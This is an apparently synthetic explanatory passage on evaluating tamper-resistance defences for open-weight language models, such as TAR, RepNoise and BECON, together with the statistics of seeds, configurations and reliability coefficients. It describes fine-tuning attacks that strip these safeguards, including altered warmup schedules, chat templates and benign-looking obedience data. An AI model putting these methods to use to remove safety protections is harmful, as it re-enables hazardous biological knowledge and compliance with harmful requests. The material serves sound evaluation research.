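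$$0.72 + (0.69 - 0.72) + (0.70 - 0.72) = 0.67$$

It is actually 0.31. In this example, safety collapses when the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps exceeds about 0.055, as if the weights had to move a certain distance before the safeguard failed. Raising only one of the two settings doesn't move them far enough. Real models may not follow such a simple rule, and TAR failed at a smaller learning rate with the same number of steps.

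The result also depends on the base configuration. If the evaluator had started from the bottom right corner, the first run would have revealed the failure. This is a reason to use the attack that works best on an undefended model as the base, rather than a convenient default.

The evaluator can find the failure by running all nine cells of the grid, but would probably find it in fewer runs by sampling cells at random. If the evaluator picks five of the nine cells at random, the same number of runs as changing one setting at a time, there is a 95% chance of including at least one of the three scores below 0.5. The chance of including the lowest score is only 56%, so a random sample is better for showing that a weakness exists than for measuring how bad it is.

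More generally, suppose that a fraction $p$ of all configurations in the chosen ranges break the model. The chance that $n$ independent random attacks include at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a fraction $p$ of configurations break the model, then $n$ attacks chosen independently at random have a $1-(1-p)^n$ chance of including at least one that works. With 40 attacks, that chance is 87% if one configuration in twenty breaks the model, but only 33% if one in a hundred does. Reaching 95% takes about $3/p$ attacks, which is 60 in the first case and 300 in the second. Hossain and colleagues run 40 trials, but their search software uses earlier results to choose later trials, so the formula is only a rough guide to what they can find.

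Random sampling makes it harder to tell which setting made an attack succeed, because any two runs usually differ in several settings. To find out, the evaluator can take a configuration that broke the model and change its settings back one by one until the attack stops working. To compare models, the evaluator should test them all on the same sampled configurations. Otherwise, one model may rank higher only because it was tested against weaker attacks.

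The evaluator can also combine the designs by running a small grid over some settings and drawing the rest at random for each run. A grid of three learning rates, three attack lengths and two training methods takes 18 runs, less than half as many as 40 random trials, and covers every combination of the settings that seem most likely to interact.

### Attacks that the defence was trained against

A defence can do well in a test simply because its developer trained it on the same attacks. TamperTest's attacks, for example, closely resemble the six that Tamirisa and colleagues simulated to train TAR for biosecurity, although the simulated attacks lasted only 64 steps.

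Tamirisa and colleagues went further in most of their 26 test attacks. TAR withstood attacks almost eight times as long as those in training, and its accuracy stayed at 24% when the attack used hazardous text that was not used in its training. Its protection therefore carried over to some unfamiliar conditions, but not to the learning rates and training methods in the next table. The table shows accuracy after attack for three TAR models, each built to restrict knowledge of one subject.

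| Attack | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base attack | 25% | 23–25% | 25–28% |
| Learning rate ten times smaller | 60–61% | 27–30% | 25–26% |
| Learning rate that falls and restarts | 52–53% | 25% | 33–36% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 62–68% | 32–38% | 34–36% |
| Undefended model, for comparison | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |

The smaller learning rate removed most of the protection in biosecurity but had little effect in the other two subjects, even though Tamirisa and colleagues had used the same two learning rates to train all three models. Low-rank fine-tuning was the only change in the table that clearly weakened all three. This pattern would have been difficult to predict from the list of training attacks, so an evaluator can't safely test one unfamiliar setting and assume the others will behave the same way. These, too, are the developers' own results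 from 2024.

The tests of TAR's refusal version were narrower. All five attacks used AdamW and full fine-tuning, as the training attacks had, and their learning rates (0.00001 to 0.00004) fell within the training range (0.000002 to 0.00004). The attacks used new data and ran longer than those in training, but none used low-rank fine-tuning, which had done the most damage in the biosecurity tests.

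Developers can repair a weakness by adding the attack to the training set. An earlier version of TAR was vulnerable to an attack that switches between harmless and hazardous text partway through. Its accuracy averaged 58.7% after two such attacks and 44.9% over all 26 attacks. When Tamirisa and colleagues included a short version of the switch in training, these figures fell to 29.7% and 35.2%.

The improvement on those two attacks can account for only 2.2 points of the 9.7-point fall in the overall average, because they are two out of 26. Most of the fall must have come from other attacks, so the training improved TAR's resistance to more than the switching attack. This is encouraging, but the switching attack can no longer show how well TAR resists unfamiliar attacks. To test that, the evaluator needs a list of every attack the developer used during development, and some configurations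 that aren't on it. The new configurations should differ in training method and learning rate as well as data.

Training and testing sometimes overlap by accident. Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that their software had been replacing their chosen seeds with a default one. As a result, the test attacks in their first release presented the data only in orders already used in TAR's training. After they fixed this, TAR's resistance was still consistent for 500 steps, but in attacks of 1,000 steps it varied with the order of the data.

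### A positive control for each configuration

A defended model may survive an attack only because the attack doesn't work on any model. To rule this out, the evaluator can run the same configuration on a comparable model without the defence. Laboratories call this kind of check a positive control. They test a sample known to be positive to make sure the test can detect it. If the configuration also fails on the undefended model, its failure on the defended model isn't evidence that the defence works.

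For refusal, the control can be the ordinary chat model from which the developer built the defended one. Tamirisa and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Jailbreaks succeeded 14.7% of the time before their five attacks and 72.5% afterwards, so the attacks could remove refusals.

A model with a weak defence such as RMU is a better control for suppressed knowledge than an undefended model, because it can show whether the attack brings that knowledge back. An undefended model can already answer the questions, so a high score after the attack shows only that the attack didn't destroy its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues made a closely matched control of this kind by applying circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting) to a model with the same architecture as their filtered models. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no such effect on the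 filtered models.

TAR's 23% accuracy after one of the chemical security attacks isn't evidence of tamper resistance, because the attack seems to have damaged the models instead of recovering their knowledge. The attack switched between harmless and hazardous text at the higher of the two learning rates. In the same experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues, four weaker defences also scored only 23–32% afterwards, even though two of them had barely suppressed any chemical knowledge and scored about 50% before the attack. Without these weaker defences as a control, TAR's result would look like complete success.

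An evaluator could require an attack to restore at least half of the accuracy that RMU had removed. All 26 biosecurity attacks meet this standard. In chemical security, 3 of the 24 attacks fail it, all at the higher learning rate, and TAR scored 23% after each of them. Leaving them out raises TAR's average accuracy by only about half a percentage point, so including them made the defence look only slightly stronger, though they would have a larger effect in a smaller suite.

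Using more than one control is safer. LLMU, another method for suppressing knowledge, failed against most of the biosecurity attacks but stayed at 27–30% when the attacker used stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer than AdamW. The same attacks raised the other three weak defences to 70% or more. With LLMU as the only control, an evaluator would have discarded an attack that works well on other models.

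A configuration that fails on every control is still worth running on the defended model, because an attacker needs only one configuration that works on that model. If the attack succeeds, the result counts in full, but if it fails, the result should be ignored.

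## How much scores move between runs and between settings

An evaluator who has chosen a set of attacks should first repeat some of them with only the seed changed. Scores almost always vary between seeds, so without these repeats the evaluator can't tell whether a difference between two settings is a real effect or noise. For example, Dahlgren and Muhamed's model scored 0.022 lower at the smaller batch size. That drop is a real effect of the change if repeat runs at one batch size usually differ by 0.002, but it could easily be noise if they usually differ by 0.03.

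The evaluator needs to repeat at least one attack a few times, with different seeds, on every model in the comparison, because scores vary far more between seeds for some defences than for others. These repeats don't measure the random error that comes from the choice of test questions, because the questions normally stay the same.

### Error from the choice of questions

An exam score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the exam. Suppose a model would answer a fraction $p$ of a very large pool of questions correctly. Its score on $n$ questions drawn at random from that pool has a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of

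$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.05 with 100 questions, as in TamperTest, and 0.017 with the 868 questions in O'Brien and colleagues' harder version of WMDP-bio.

TamperTest then multiplies safety by capability. If capability is 0.6, an error of 0.05 in safety becomes an error of 0.03 in the product. The capability exams have their own error, about 0.028 for 300 questions at 60% accuracy, which contributes an error of 0.014 to the product when safety is 0.5. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is about 0.033.

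The TRI averages this product over six checkpoints. TamperTest uses the same questions at each checkpoint, and a model that happens to answer unusually many of them correctly before the attack will probably still answer many correctly at step 300. The errors at the six checkpoints are therefore similar and hardly cancel out, so the error in the TRI stays closer to 0.03 than to the figure of about 0.014 expected if every checkpoint used new questions.

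Reusing the questions also hides this error from anyone who checks only the spread of the scores, because the scores can be close together even when all of them are 0.03 too high. To find the error, the evaluator has to test the attacked models on a second set of questions or calculate it from the formula.

Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than these figures suggest, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. Let $b$ be the fraction of questions that only the first model gets right, and $c$ the fraction that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is $b - c$, and its standard error is

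$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

When two models answer the same questions, those that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the standard error of the difference between their scores. Suppose both models have 50% accuracy. If each answers its own set of 100 questions, the standard error is 0.071. If they answer the same 100 and disagree on 20, with each model right on ten of those, it is 0.045. With ten disagreements, split evenly, it is 0.032.

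The same reasoning applies to one model under two attacks, where there may be even fewer disagreements. The 0.022 difference between batch sizes could therefore still be meaningful, even with an error of 0.03 in each TRI. But pairing can't resolve the smallest gaps in TamperTest's ranking. With only ten disagreements and a capability of 0.6, the error at a single checkpoint is still 0.019, while the gap between the LAT model and Llama 3.2 3B is 0.001. The paired calculation also needs the answers to individual questions, so evaluators should publish those as well as the totals.

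### When the first seed gives the wrong order

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) reports in an appendix that the seed could decide whether its defence, RepNoise, worked. At a learning rate of 0.00008, the defence withstood three passes through the attack data with a seed of 17 but failed after one pass with a seed of 7, although it held at lower rates with that seed.

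The main paper reports results for a seed of 42 and omits averages over seeds because of this sensitivity, an acknowledged limitation. The appendix says that the seeds were "cherry-picked as the standard seed of 42 was used". A "not" is probably missing, since using a standard seed is a reason to deny cherry-picking. Even if the seed wasn't cherry-picked, results from one seed can't show how different they would have been with another.

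*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, the paper that introduced BECON, shows the same instability. BECON is designed to make the harmful loss nearly flat around the released weights, so that the first steps of an attack achieve little. After an attack, its developers measured what percentage of the model's responses to 699 malicious questions a classifier flagged as harmful. They ran most of their attacks on open-weight models with only one seed, then ran two of the attacks with two more seeds.

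| Attack | Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes through the data | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| 20 passes through the data | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| Learning rate of 0.00005 | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| Learning rate of 0.00005 | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

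In both attacks, RepNoise looks much better than BECON on the first seed and worse on the other two. The choice of questions can't explain this. With 699 questions and 30% harmful responses, the standard error is 1.7 points, while RepNoise's scores differ between seeds by up to 29 points in one attack and 37 in the other.

These repeats also indicate that RepNoise may well start to fail at a lower learning rate than the single-seed results suggest. In the main comparison of learning rates, it scored 13.0 at 0.00001, 9.6 at 0.00005 and 54.5 at 0.0001, which places the failure between the last two rates. But the other two seeds at 0.00005 scored 46.2 and 42.2, so the first seed's 9.6 may well have been a lucky exception.

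BECON's score rose from 1.0 to 34.3 between the first two of those learning rates. Its three runs at the higher rate scored within 1.5 points of one another, so the learning rate very probably caused the rise. Without the repeated runs, we would have no more reason to trust this change than the changes in RepNoise's scores.

BECON's mean is 6.8 points better in the first attack, but the standard error of that difference is about 8.6 points, because there are only three seeds and the scores vary so much. The evidence that RepNoise is less predictable is much stronger than the evidence that it is worse on average. BECON's developers chose to repeat these two attacks because BECON had lost on the first seed. They didn't repeat the attacks BECON had won, where another seed might have helped RepNoise.

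Small differences between other defences are just as uncertain. Booster had a lower harmfulness score than BECON in five of the six attacks that varied the number of passes, by at most 3.15 points. BECON had the lower score at five of six learning rates, in one case by 0.15 points. BECON's scores differed by 2.9 points between seeds in the attack with 20 passes, so one run of each defence isn't enough to tell which is better.

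### Repeating the published attacks on RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check of how much published results depend on such choices, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They downloaded the models released by the developers of RepNoise and TAR, repeated some of the developers' own attacks, and then changed the seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template and the data. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which both defences were meant to withstand.

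The RepNoise attack code didn't shuffle the training data, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. They used three learning rates, with either 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples. At the two higher rates, 0.00006 and 0.00008, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat model after the same attack.

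For TAR, they repeated three attacks of 1,000 steps, again five times each. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions from about 25% to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was over 60%, not far below the undefended model's 70.5%.

The originally published results for both defences fell within the range of the new ones. The developers hadn't reported anything false, but each figure was just one result from a wide range of possible ones. Suppose an attack succeeds in 40% of runs. A single run will fail 60% of the time, and three runs will all fail 22% of the time. Even five failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 45%, at 95% confidence.

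Without shuffling, the attack may have had no random element, in which case the seeds of 17 and 7 in the RepNoise appendix probably changed the training of the defence. A developer who gets a weak model from one seed can train another and release the better one, whereas an attacker can try several seeds on whatever the developer releases. Evaluators should therefore state whether they repeated the defence training, the attack or both. Repeating only the attack measures how reliable one released model is, but gives little evidence of whether the defence would work if trained again.

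Next, Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used Hugging Face trainer but kept the same hyperparameters. The attack on RepNoise became stronger and more consistent, and the defended model was then as vulnerable as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also tended to become more stable and successful.

A fault in the RepNoise attack code may explain part of this. Training software adds padding tokens to shorter examples to make all examples in a batch the same length, and the loss should exclude these tokens. The RepNoise code computed the loss on the prompt, the answer and the padding, so part of each update taught the model to predict padding instead of harmful answers. Qi and colleagues computed the loss only on the answers.

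They describe the trainer as the only difference between the two sets of RepNoise tests, but their appendix mentions that the answers for grading were also generated differently. The original code always chose the most probable next token, while theirs picked tokens partly at random. The trainer is still the likelier cause of such a large change, but the comparison doesn't completely isolate its effect.

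Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the RepNoise test questions were in the data that RepNoise's developers had used both to train the defence and to attack it. This overlap could bias the score in either direction, because it could help either the defence or the attack. Qi and colleagues kept it in their main tests to stay close to the original. BECON's developers later used separate data for the defence, the attack and the test, so their RepNoise scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

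### A schedule that removes TAR's protection

One of the original attacks on TAR used a warmup, raising the learning rate gradually over the first 30 steps and then holding it constant. This attack succeeded on some of the five seeds and failed on others. Qi and colleagues extended the warmup to 100 steps and let the learning rate taper off afterwards. With these changes, the attack largely restored the model's accuracy every time.

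Qi and colleagues designed this schedule after looking at the loss during the original attacks. In the first few steps, the gradients were extremely large and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that the oversized updates damaged the model, so it scored badly on the exam. The longer warmup keeps the first updates small, so the spike mostly disappears and the loss falls smoothly to almost zero. TAR may therefore work largely by making the start of training unstable, and an attacker can avoid this instability with a routine setting.

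This explanation fits two other results. In Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests, a learning rate ten times smaller removed most of TAR's protection in biosecurity, and a smaller learning rate makes the first updates smaller. The explanation could also account for why the seed matters so much, because the order of the data determines which examples the model sees while the gradients are largest. Neither link is proven, but recording the gradients in the first steps of each run could test both.

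If the explanation is right, running the original attack with more seeds is a slow way to find the weakness. Five runs with the short warmup ranged from failure to success, while the new schedule succeeded consistently. A large spread between seeds can be a sign that a small change in settings would make the attack reliable, so the loss curves of the failed runs are worth checking before averaging the results.

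### Changing the prompt without attacking the model

The prompt template made a large difference even before any fine-tuning. The standard WMDP-bio test gives the model a bare question and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The first TAR model released scored about 25% on this test, the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions inside Llama 3's chat template, the markup that separates turns in a conversation. The model then often replied in ordinary sentences, so they had GPT-4o and human readers separately identify which option it had chosen. Accuracy was above 45% by either judgment.

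The model therefore still had knowledge that the standard test missed. The result is more than an artefact of the setup, because anyone who downloads the model can also use the chat template, without training data or a computing cluster.

TAR's developers then released a second model. According to the first version of Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper, the developers attributed the jump in accuracy to the retain set, the data meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities, because it had contained many biology-related examples. They removed these examples and retrained the model. The new model's accuracy no longer jumped when Qi and colleagues added the chat template, which supports the explanation.

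The repair made the model worse at answering harmless questions. Qi and colleagues asked both models 100 harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is, and measured the perplexity of the answers, which is how hard they were to predict for GPT-2, an older language model. Garbled text usually has a high perplexity. Perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second, which often answered these basic questions with nonsense.

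They also ran a wider range of tests than the developers had. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The last row is the rate at which the model complies with harmful requests, so lower is better there.

| Test | Undefended | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| TruthfulQA, common falsehoods | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| HumanEval, writing code | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
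| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

The second TAR model keeps 84% of the original model's accuracy on MMLU but 6% on GSM8K. A score that multiplies safety by capability, like the TRI, will therefore be much higher or lower for this defence depending on which exams measure capability. TamperTest's three capability exams are all multiple-choice or short-answer tests of knowledge, so repeating them with other seeds wouldn't reveal that the model can hardly do arithmetic problems any more.

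The last row shows that one kind of safeguard can strengthen while the other weakens. TAR suppressed knowledge of biology in these models but made them more willing to answer other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the training made the models partly forget their earlier refusal training, as ordinary fine-tuning can.

### Recovering harmful behaviour with harmless data

In their last set of changes, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples instead of harmful ones, testing two different sets. One taught the model to act as an absolutely obedient assistant. The other consisted of ordinary instructions and answers from a public dataset, which earlier researchers had selected because they tend to weaken safety training. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times and found that either set could largely restore the model's ability to answer harmful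 questions.

Training on the retain set with the longer warmup largely restored the TAR model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions, whether the evaluators used the developers' software or their own. The evaluators argue that the model must have had the restricted knowledge all along, because the retain set doesn't contain that knowledge and so couldn't have retaught it.

The argument is convincing for RepNoise, because 100 harmless examples can hardly teach a model to answer a wide range of harmful questions. For TAR, it depends on the retain set being free of the restricted biology, and the developers had already found biology in an earlier version of that set. The chat template results support the same conclusion without this problem, but only for the first TAR model.

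### How TAR's developers replied

Tamirisa and colleagues discussed the results with several members of Qi and colleagues' team and changed both the models and the evaluation. They cleaned the retain set and retrained the models. They also found that their earlier repeats lacked variation because the data loader, which chooses the examples for each batch, had been overriding the seeds they set. Qi and colleagues had found that shuffling might not work properly after a library function prepared the data loader for training.

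A fault like this can make a defence look stable, because if the software ignores the seed, every run repeats the same attack and gets nearly the same score. The RepNoise code had the same effect because it never shuffled the data. Before trusting a small spread between seeds, an evaluator should check that the first few batches differ between runs, and should look for a fault if the scores are exactly equal.

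With the corrected software, Tamirisa and colleagues ran a 1,000-step attack five times, and the results varied with the order of the data. They now average over three seeds. The first version of their paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, while the attacks in the later version's main suite last 500 steps.

This answers part of the criticism, because a claim about 500 steps with several seeds is narrower and better supported than the original one. But Qi and colleagues had run their repeats on the second model, so cleaning the data didn't remove the sensitivity to seeds. An average over three seeds also understates what an attacker can achieve by keeping the best of three runs. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the defense's worst result over several seeds. Publishing the individual results makes sense because readers can calculate both the average and the worst result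 from them.

Averaging over seeds doesn't account for the effect of the learning-rate schedule. In the later version, the attack whose learning rate falls and restarts still removed much of TAR's protection. Seeds and settings are separate sources of variation, so testing one thoroughly doesn't show how much the other changes the scores.

### Continuing the same attack for longer

Qi and colleagues showed that two defences could fail after small changes to the attack. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether other defences would fail if the attack continued for longer. They applied six defences to each of four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β. They attacked every defended model, and the four undefended ones, at three learning rates.

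The attack was low-rank fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers. Each run made three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps at a batch size of eight, with the data, objective and hyperparameters fixed throughout. TamperTest's 500 steps at the same batch size would cover less than half of the first pass. Zloczower and colleagues took measurements at 21 points during the attack, using a StrongREJECT grader on 1,000 new requests for harmfulness and 600 questions from four exams for capability.

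All 72 attacks on defended models left harmfulness higher than it was at release. The increase averaged 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The next table gives examples for each defence at the highest learning rate, 0.0001, unless noted otherwise.

| Defence | What the developer trains the model to do | Result of continued training |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Keep refusing when its internal activations are disturbed | On Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and capability from 0.451 to 0.537 |
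| VAA | Stay safe under small weight changes, with extra training on the examples it handles worst | On Zephyr, harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate; on Qwen3, it peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241 |
| SAM-unlearning | Forget harmful answers even when its weights change slightly | On Llama-3.1, harmfulness ended at 0.515–0.527; the Zephyr version was already more harmful at release than most others |
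| Booster | Learn little from a simulated harmful training step | On Llama-3.1, harmfulness ended at 0.515–0.527 |
| CTRAP | Become useless after a simulated harmful training step | On Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| SDD | Answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text | On Llama-3.1, harmfulness ended at 0.515–0.527 |

All six defended versions of Llama-3.1 ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. With 1,000 requests, the standard error of an average score can be as high as 0.016, so these differences are too small to rank the defences. A much shorter attack could have produced a clear ranking, but of how quickly each defence failed.

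Zloczower and colleagues used one seed per run. Given the RepNoise results, an individual figure such as Vaccine's 0.393 needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. The overall direction is much more reliable, because seed noise can raise or lower a score and is very unlikely to raise it in all 72 attacks, by an average of 0.372. The 72 runs aren't fully independent, since they cover 24 defended models at three learning rates each, but the same pattern appears on all four base models.

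VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception. The defence kept harmfulness low at all three learning rates, so a lucky seed can't easily explain the result. However, the model had lost much of its general ability before the attack began. Its capability score was 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 for undefended Zephyr, and it fell to 0.378 at the highest learning rate.

CTRAP's result can depend heavily on how a score treats losses of capability. Judged by harmfulness alone, the defense appears to fail completely, because its final score of 0.521 is close to that of the undefended Llama-3.1 model. Under Hossain and colleagues' rule, an attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its capability. For CTRAP on Zephyr, that threshold would be 0.517, so the attack would not count at the final checkpoint, which scored 0.501 and would miss the threshold by only about ten questions out of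 600. An earlier checkpoint might have been harmful enough while still above the threshold.

Scores partway through a long attack also differ from scores at the end of a short one. In these runs, the learning rate rose for the first 337 steps and then declined until step 3,375. An attacker planning to stop after 500 steps would probably use a much shorter warmup and could do more damage by then. An evaluator can use one long run to see whether a defence eventually fails, but needs separate short runs, each with its own learning-rate schedule, to find out how little training an attacker needs.

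## Calculating the stability of scores and rankings

An evaluator who calls results stable may mean that each model keeps roughly the same score, that the models keep the same order, or that each model stays on the same side of a pass mark. These claims need different statistics, because any one can hold while the others fail.

The invented table below shows the safety of four models after attacks under three configurations, on a scale where 1 is safest.

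| Model | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 | Configuration 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Suppose the pass mark is 0.45. Between configurations 1 and 2, no score changes by more than 0.02, the order stays the same, and A and B pass both times. Under configuration 3, A falls to 0.22, drops from first place to third and fails, although its mean score across configurations is still the highest. The other three models' pass or fail results and their order relative to one another don't change.

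If a different configuration lowered every score in the first column by 0.20, the order would stay the same, but B would fail. Conversely, two models that score 0.90 and 0.91 can swap places without either coming close to failing.

For verdicts, it is often enough to count the models that get the same verdict under every configuration. Three of the four models do, and A doesn't. The evaluator should also report how far each score is from the pass mark, since B passes by only 0.05 under configuration 3. A would pass on its mean score, but an attacker could choose configuration 3, under which A fails.

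### Testing whether a score stays the same

A test with few runs can miss a large difference between two configurations, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that their scores are the same. An equivalence test avoids this problem. The evaluator decides in advance on a margin, the smallest difference in either direction that would matter, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the actual difference. The scores count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

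Suppose the margin is 0.05 and the measured difference is 0.02. With a standard error of 0.01, the interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.036, so the scores are equivalent even though they probably differ slightly. With a standard error of 0.03, the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.07, and the evaluator can't conclude that the scores differ or that they are equivalent.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used this test on six untampered models. It compared their scores on four safety benchmarks when they answered directly and when they worked inside scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work into several steps or calls. The margin was 2 percentage points. The ReAct scaffold lowered the average score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin.

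A scaffold with several cooperating agents also lowered the average by 0.8 points and passed the test, but it lowered scores on a bias benchmark by 7.6 points and raised them on TruthfulQA by 4.1. Another scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts and combines the answers. It changed the average score for avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by only 0.2 points, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Meta's Llama 4 gained 18.8. Evaluators therefore have to test each model separately before claiming that each keeps its score.

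### Splitting the variation into components

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, measures how differently models respond to a change of configuration by splitting the variation in scores into parts. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that older test theory has a single error term, while this method estimates a separate variance for each source of error. The sources in a tampering test are the attack configurations and the seeds, just as they might be the raters and the questions in an exam.

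The score of model $m$ under configuration $c$ with seed $s$ is

$$X_{mcs} = \mu + a_m + b_c + (ab)_{mc} + e_{mcs}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The model effect $a_m$ is how far a model's average lies above or below $\mu$, and the configuration effect $b_c$ is how much a configuration raises or lowers scores across models. The interaction $(ab)_{mc}$ is the extra change specific to one combination of model and configuration, and $e_{mcs}$ is the noise between seeds.

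One run per cell, as in the invented table, is not enough to separate the interaction from the noise, so the two together form the residual. Separating them takes genuine repeat runs. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of language models as judges, Anand (2026) found that 99.8% of the repeated requests had at first returned a stored copy of the earlier response, which made the noise look like zero.

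A residual is a model's actual score minus the score it would have if the model and configuration effects simply added up. For example, model A's mean is 0.60, and configuration 3's mean is 0.32, which is 0.12 below the overall mean of 0.44. If the two effects added up, A would score 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 under configuration 3. It scores 0.22, so its residual is −0.26.

To get the residual variance, the evaluator squares all twelve residuals, adds them up and divides by the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information left after estimating the means. For four models and three configurations, that number is (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6:

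$$\text{var(residual)} = \frac{0.1376}{6} = 0.0229$$

The variance of the four model means is 0.0331, but some of this comes from the residual, because each mean is an average of only three scores. Subtracting that part leaves the variance due to the models:

$$\text{var}(m) = 0.0331 - \frac{0.0229}{3} = 0.0254$$

Similarly, the variance of the three configuration means is 0.0108, and subtracting 0.0229/4 leaves an estimated variance of 0.0051 for the configurations. When the true variance is small, these estimates can be slightly negative, and evaluators then usually set them to zero.

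### One coefficient for rankings and another for scores

The ranking coefficient compares the variance between models with the error that can change their order. If each model's score is an average over $n$ configurations, then

$$G_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\text{var}(m)}{\text{var}(m) + \text{var(residual)}/n}$$

The configuration effect doesn't appear in this formula, because a configuration that lowers every score equally leaves the order unchanged. The coefficient for absolute scores counts it as error:

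$$G_{\text{abs}} = \frac{\text{var}(m)}{\text{var}(m) + \left[\text{var}(c) + \text{var(residual)}\right]/n}$$

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms relative and absolute reliability. Both coefficients run from 0 to 1. The table below gives the results for the four invented models.

| | Configurations 1 and 2 | All three configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models | 0.0613 | 0.0254 |
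| Variance between configurations | 0 | 0.0051 |
| Residual variance | 0.0003 | 0.0229 |
| Ranking coefficient | 0.998 | 0.77 |
| Absolute coefficient | 0.998 | 0.73 |

Even a high absolute coefficient doesn't show that scores stay the same, because it measures error relative to the differences between models. For example, over configuration 1 and the configuration that lowers every score in the first column by 0.20, the ranking coefficient is 1 and the absolute coefficient is still 0.87. To support a claim about the scores themselves, the evaluator needs to measure the change in the score's own units, as in the equivalence test.

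The evaluator can also use the components to predict the coefficient for a different number of configurations. With the components from all three configurations, the predicted ranking coefficient is 0.53 for a single configuration and first exceeds 0.9 with nine. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that language models recommend, uses this kind of projection to decide whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both.

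More seeds can't replace more configurations. If each configuration runs with $r$ seeds, the error in the ranking coefficient becomes

$$\frac{\text{var(interaction)}}{n} + \frac{\text{var(noise)}}{nr}$$

and the first term doesn't shrink as $r$ grows. Suppose that 0.020 of the invented residual variance is interaction and 0.003 is noise. Doubling the seeds raises the coefficient from about 0.77 to 0.78, and no number of seeds can raise it above 0.79. Doubling the configurations instead raises it to 0.87 with the same number of runs.

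### The coefficient describes the configurations and models sampled

An evaluator who stopped after configurations 1 and 2 would report a coefficient of 0.998 and might call the ranking almost perfectly reliable. Assuming the effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.97 to 1.00, which excludes the 0.77 found with all three configurations. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the configurations are a random sample of those the evaluator cares about. If the first two are near-copies of each other, the coefficient shows only that near-copies give similar results.

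The choice of pair matters just as much. With configurations 1 and 3, the ranking coefficient is 0.31 and B has a better mean than A. A coefficient is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator lists the configurations used and explains how they were chosen.

Anand found a similar effect in real data, using a panel of language models to score responses from 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt setup. On questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models, the ranking coefficient for a single judge could reach at most 0.600, even with unlimited questions, when the pool included all nine judges, and 0.798 when it included only the six current ones. The other three were a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a second copy of a judge already on the panel. Each figure is correct for its own pool, so neither means much without a description of that pool.

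The coefficient also depends on which models are in the comparison. Leaving one of the four invented models out gives very different results:

- without A, the ranking coefficient is 0.99;
- without B, it is 0.73;
- without C, it is 0.80;
- without D, it is 0.13.

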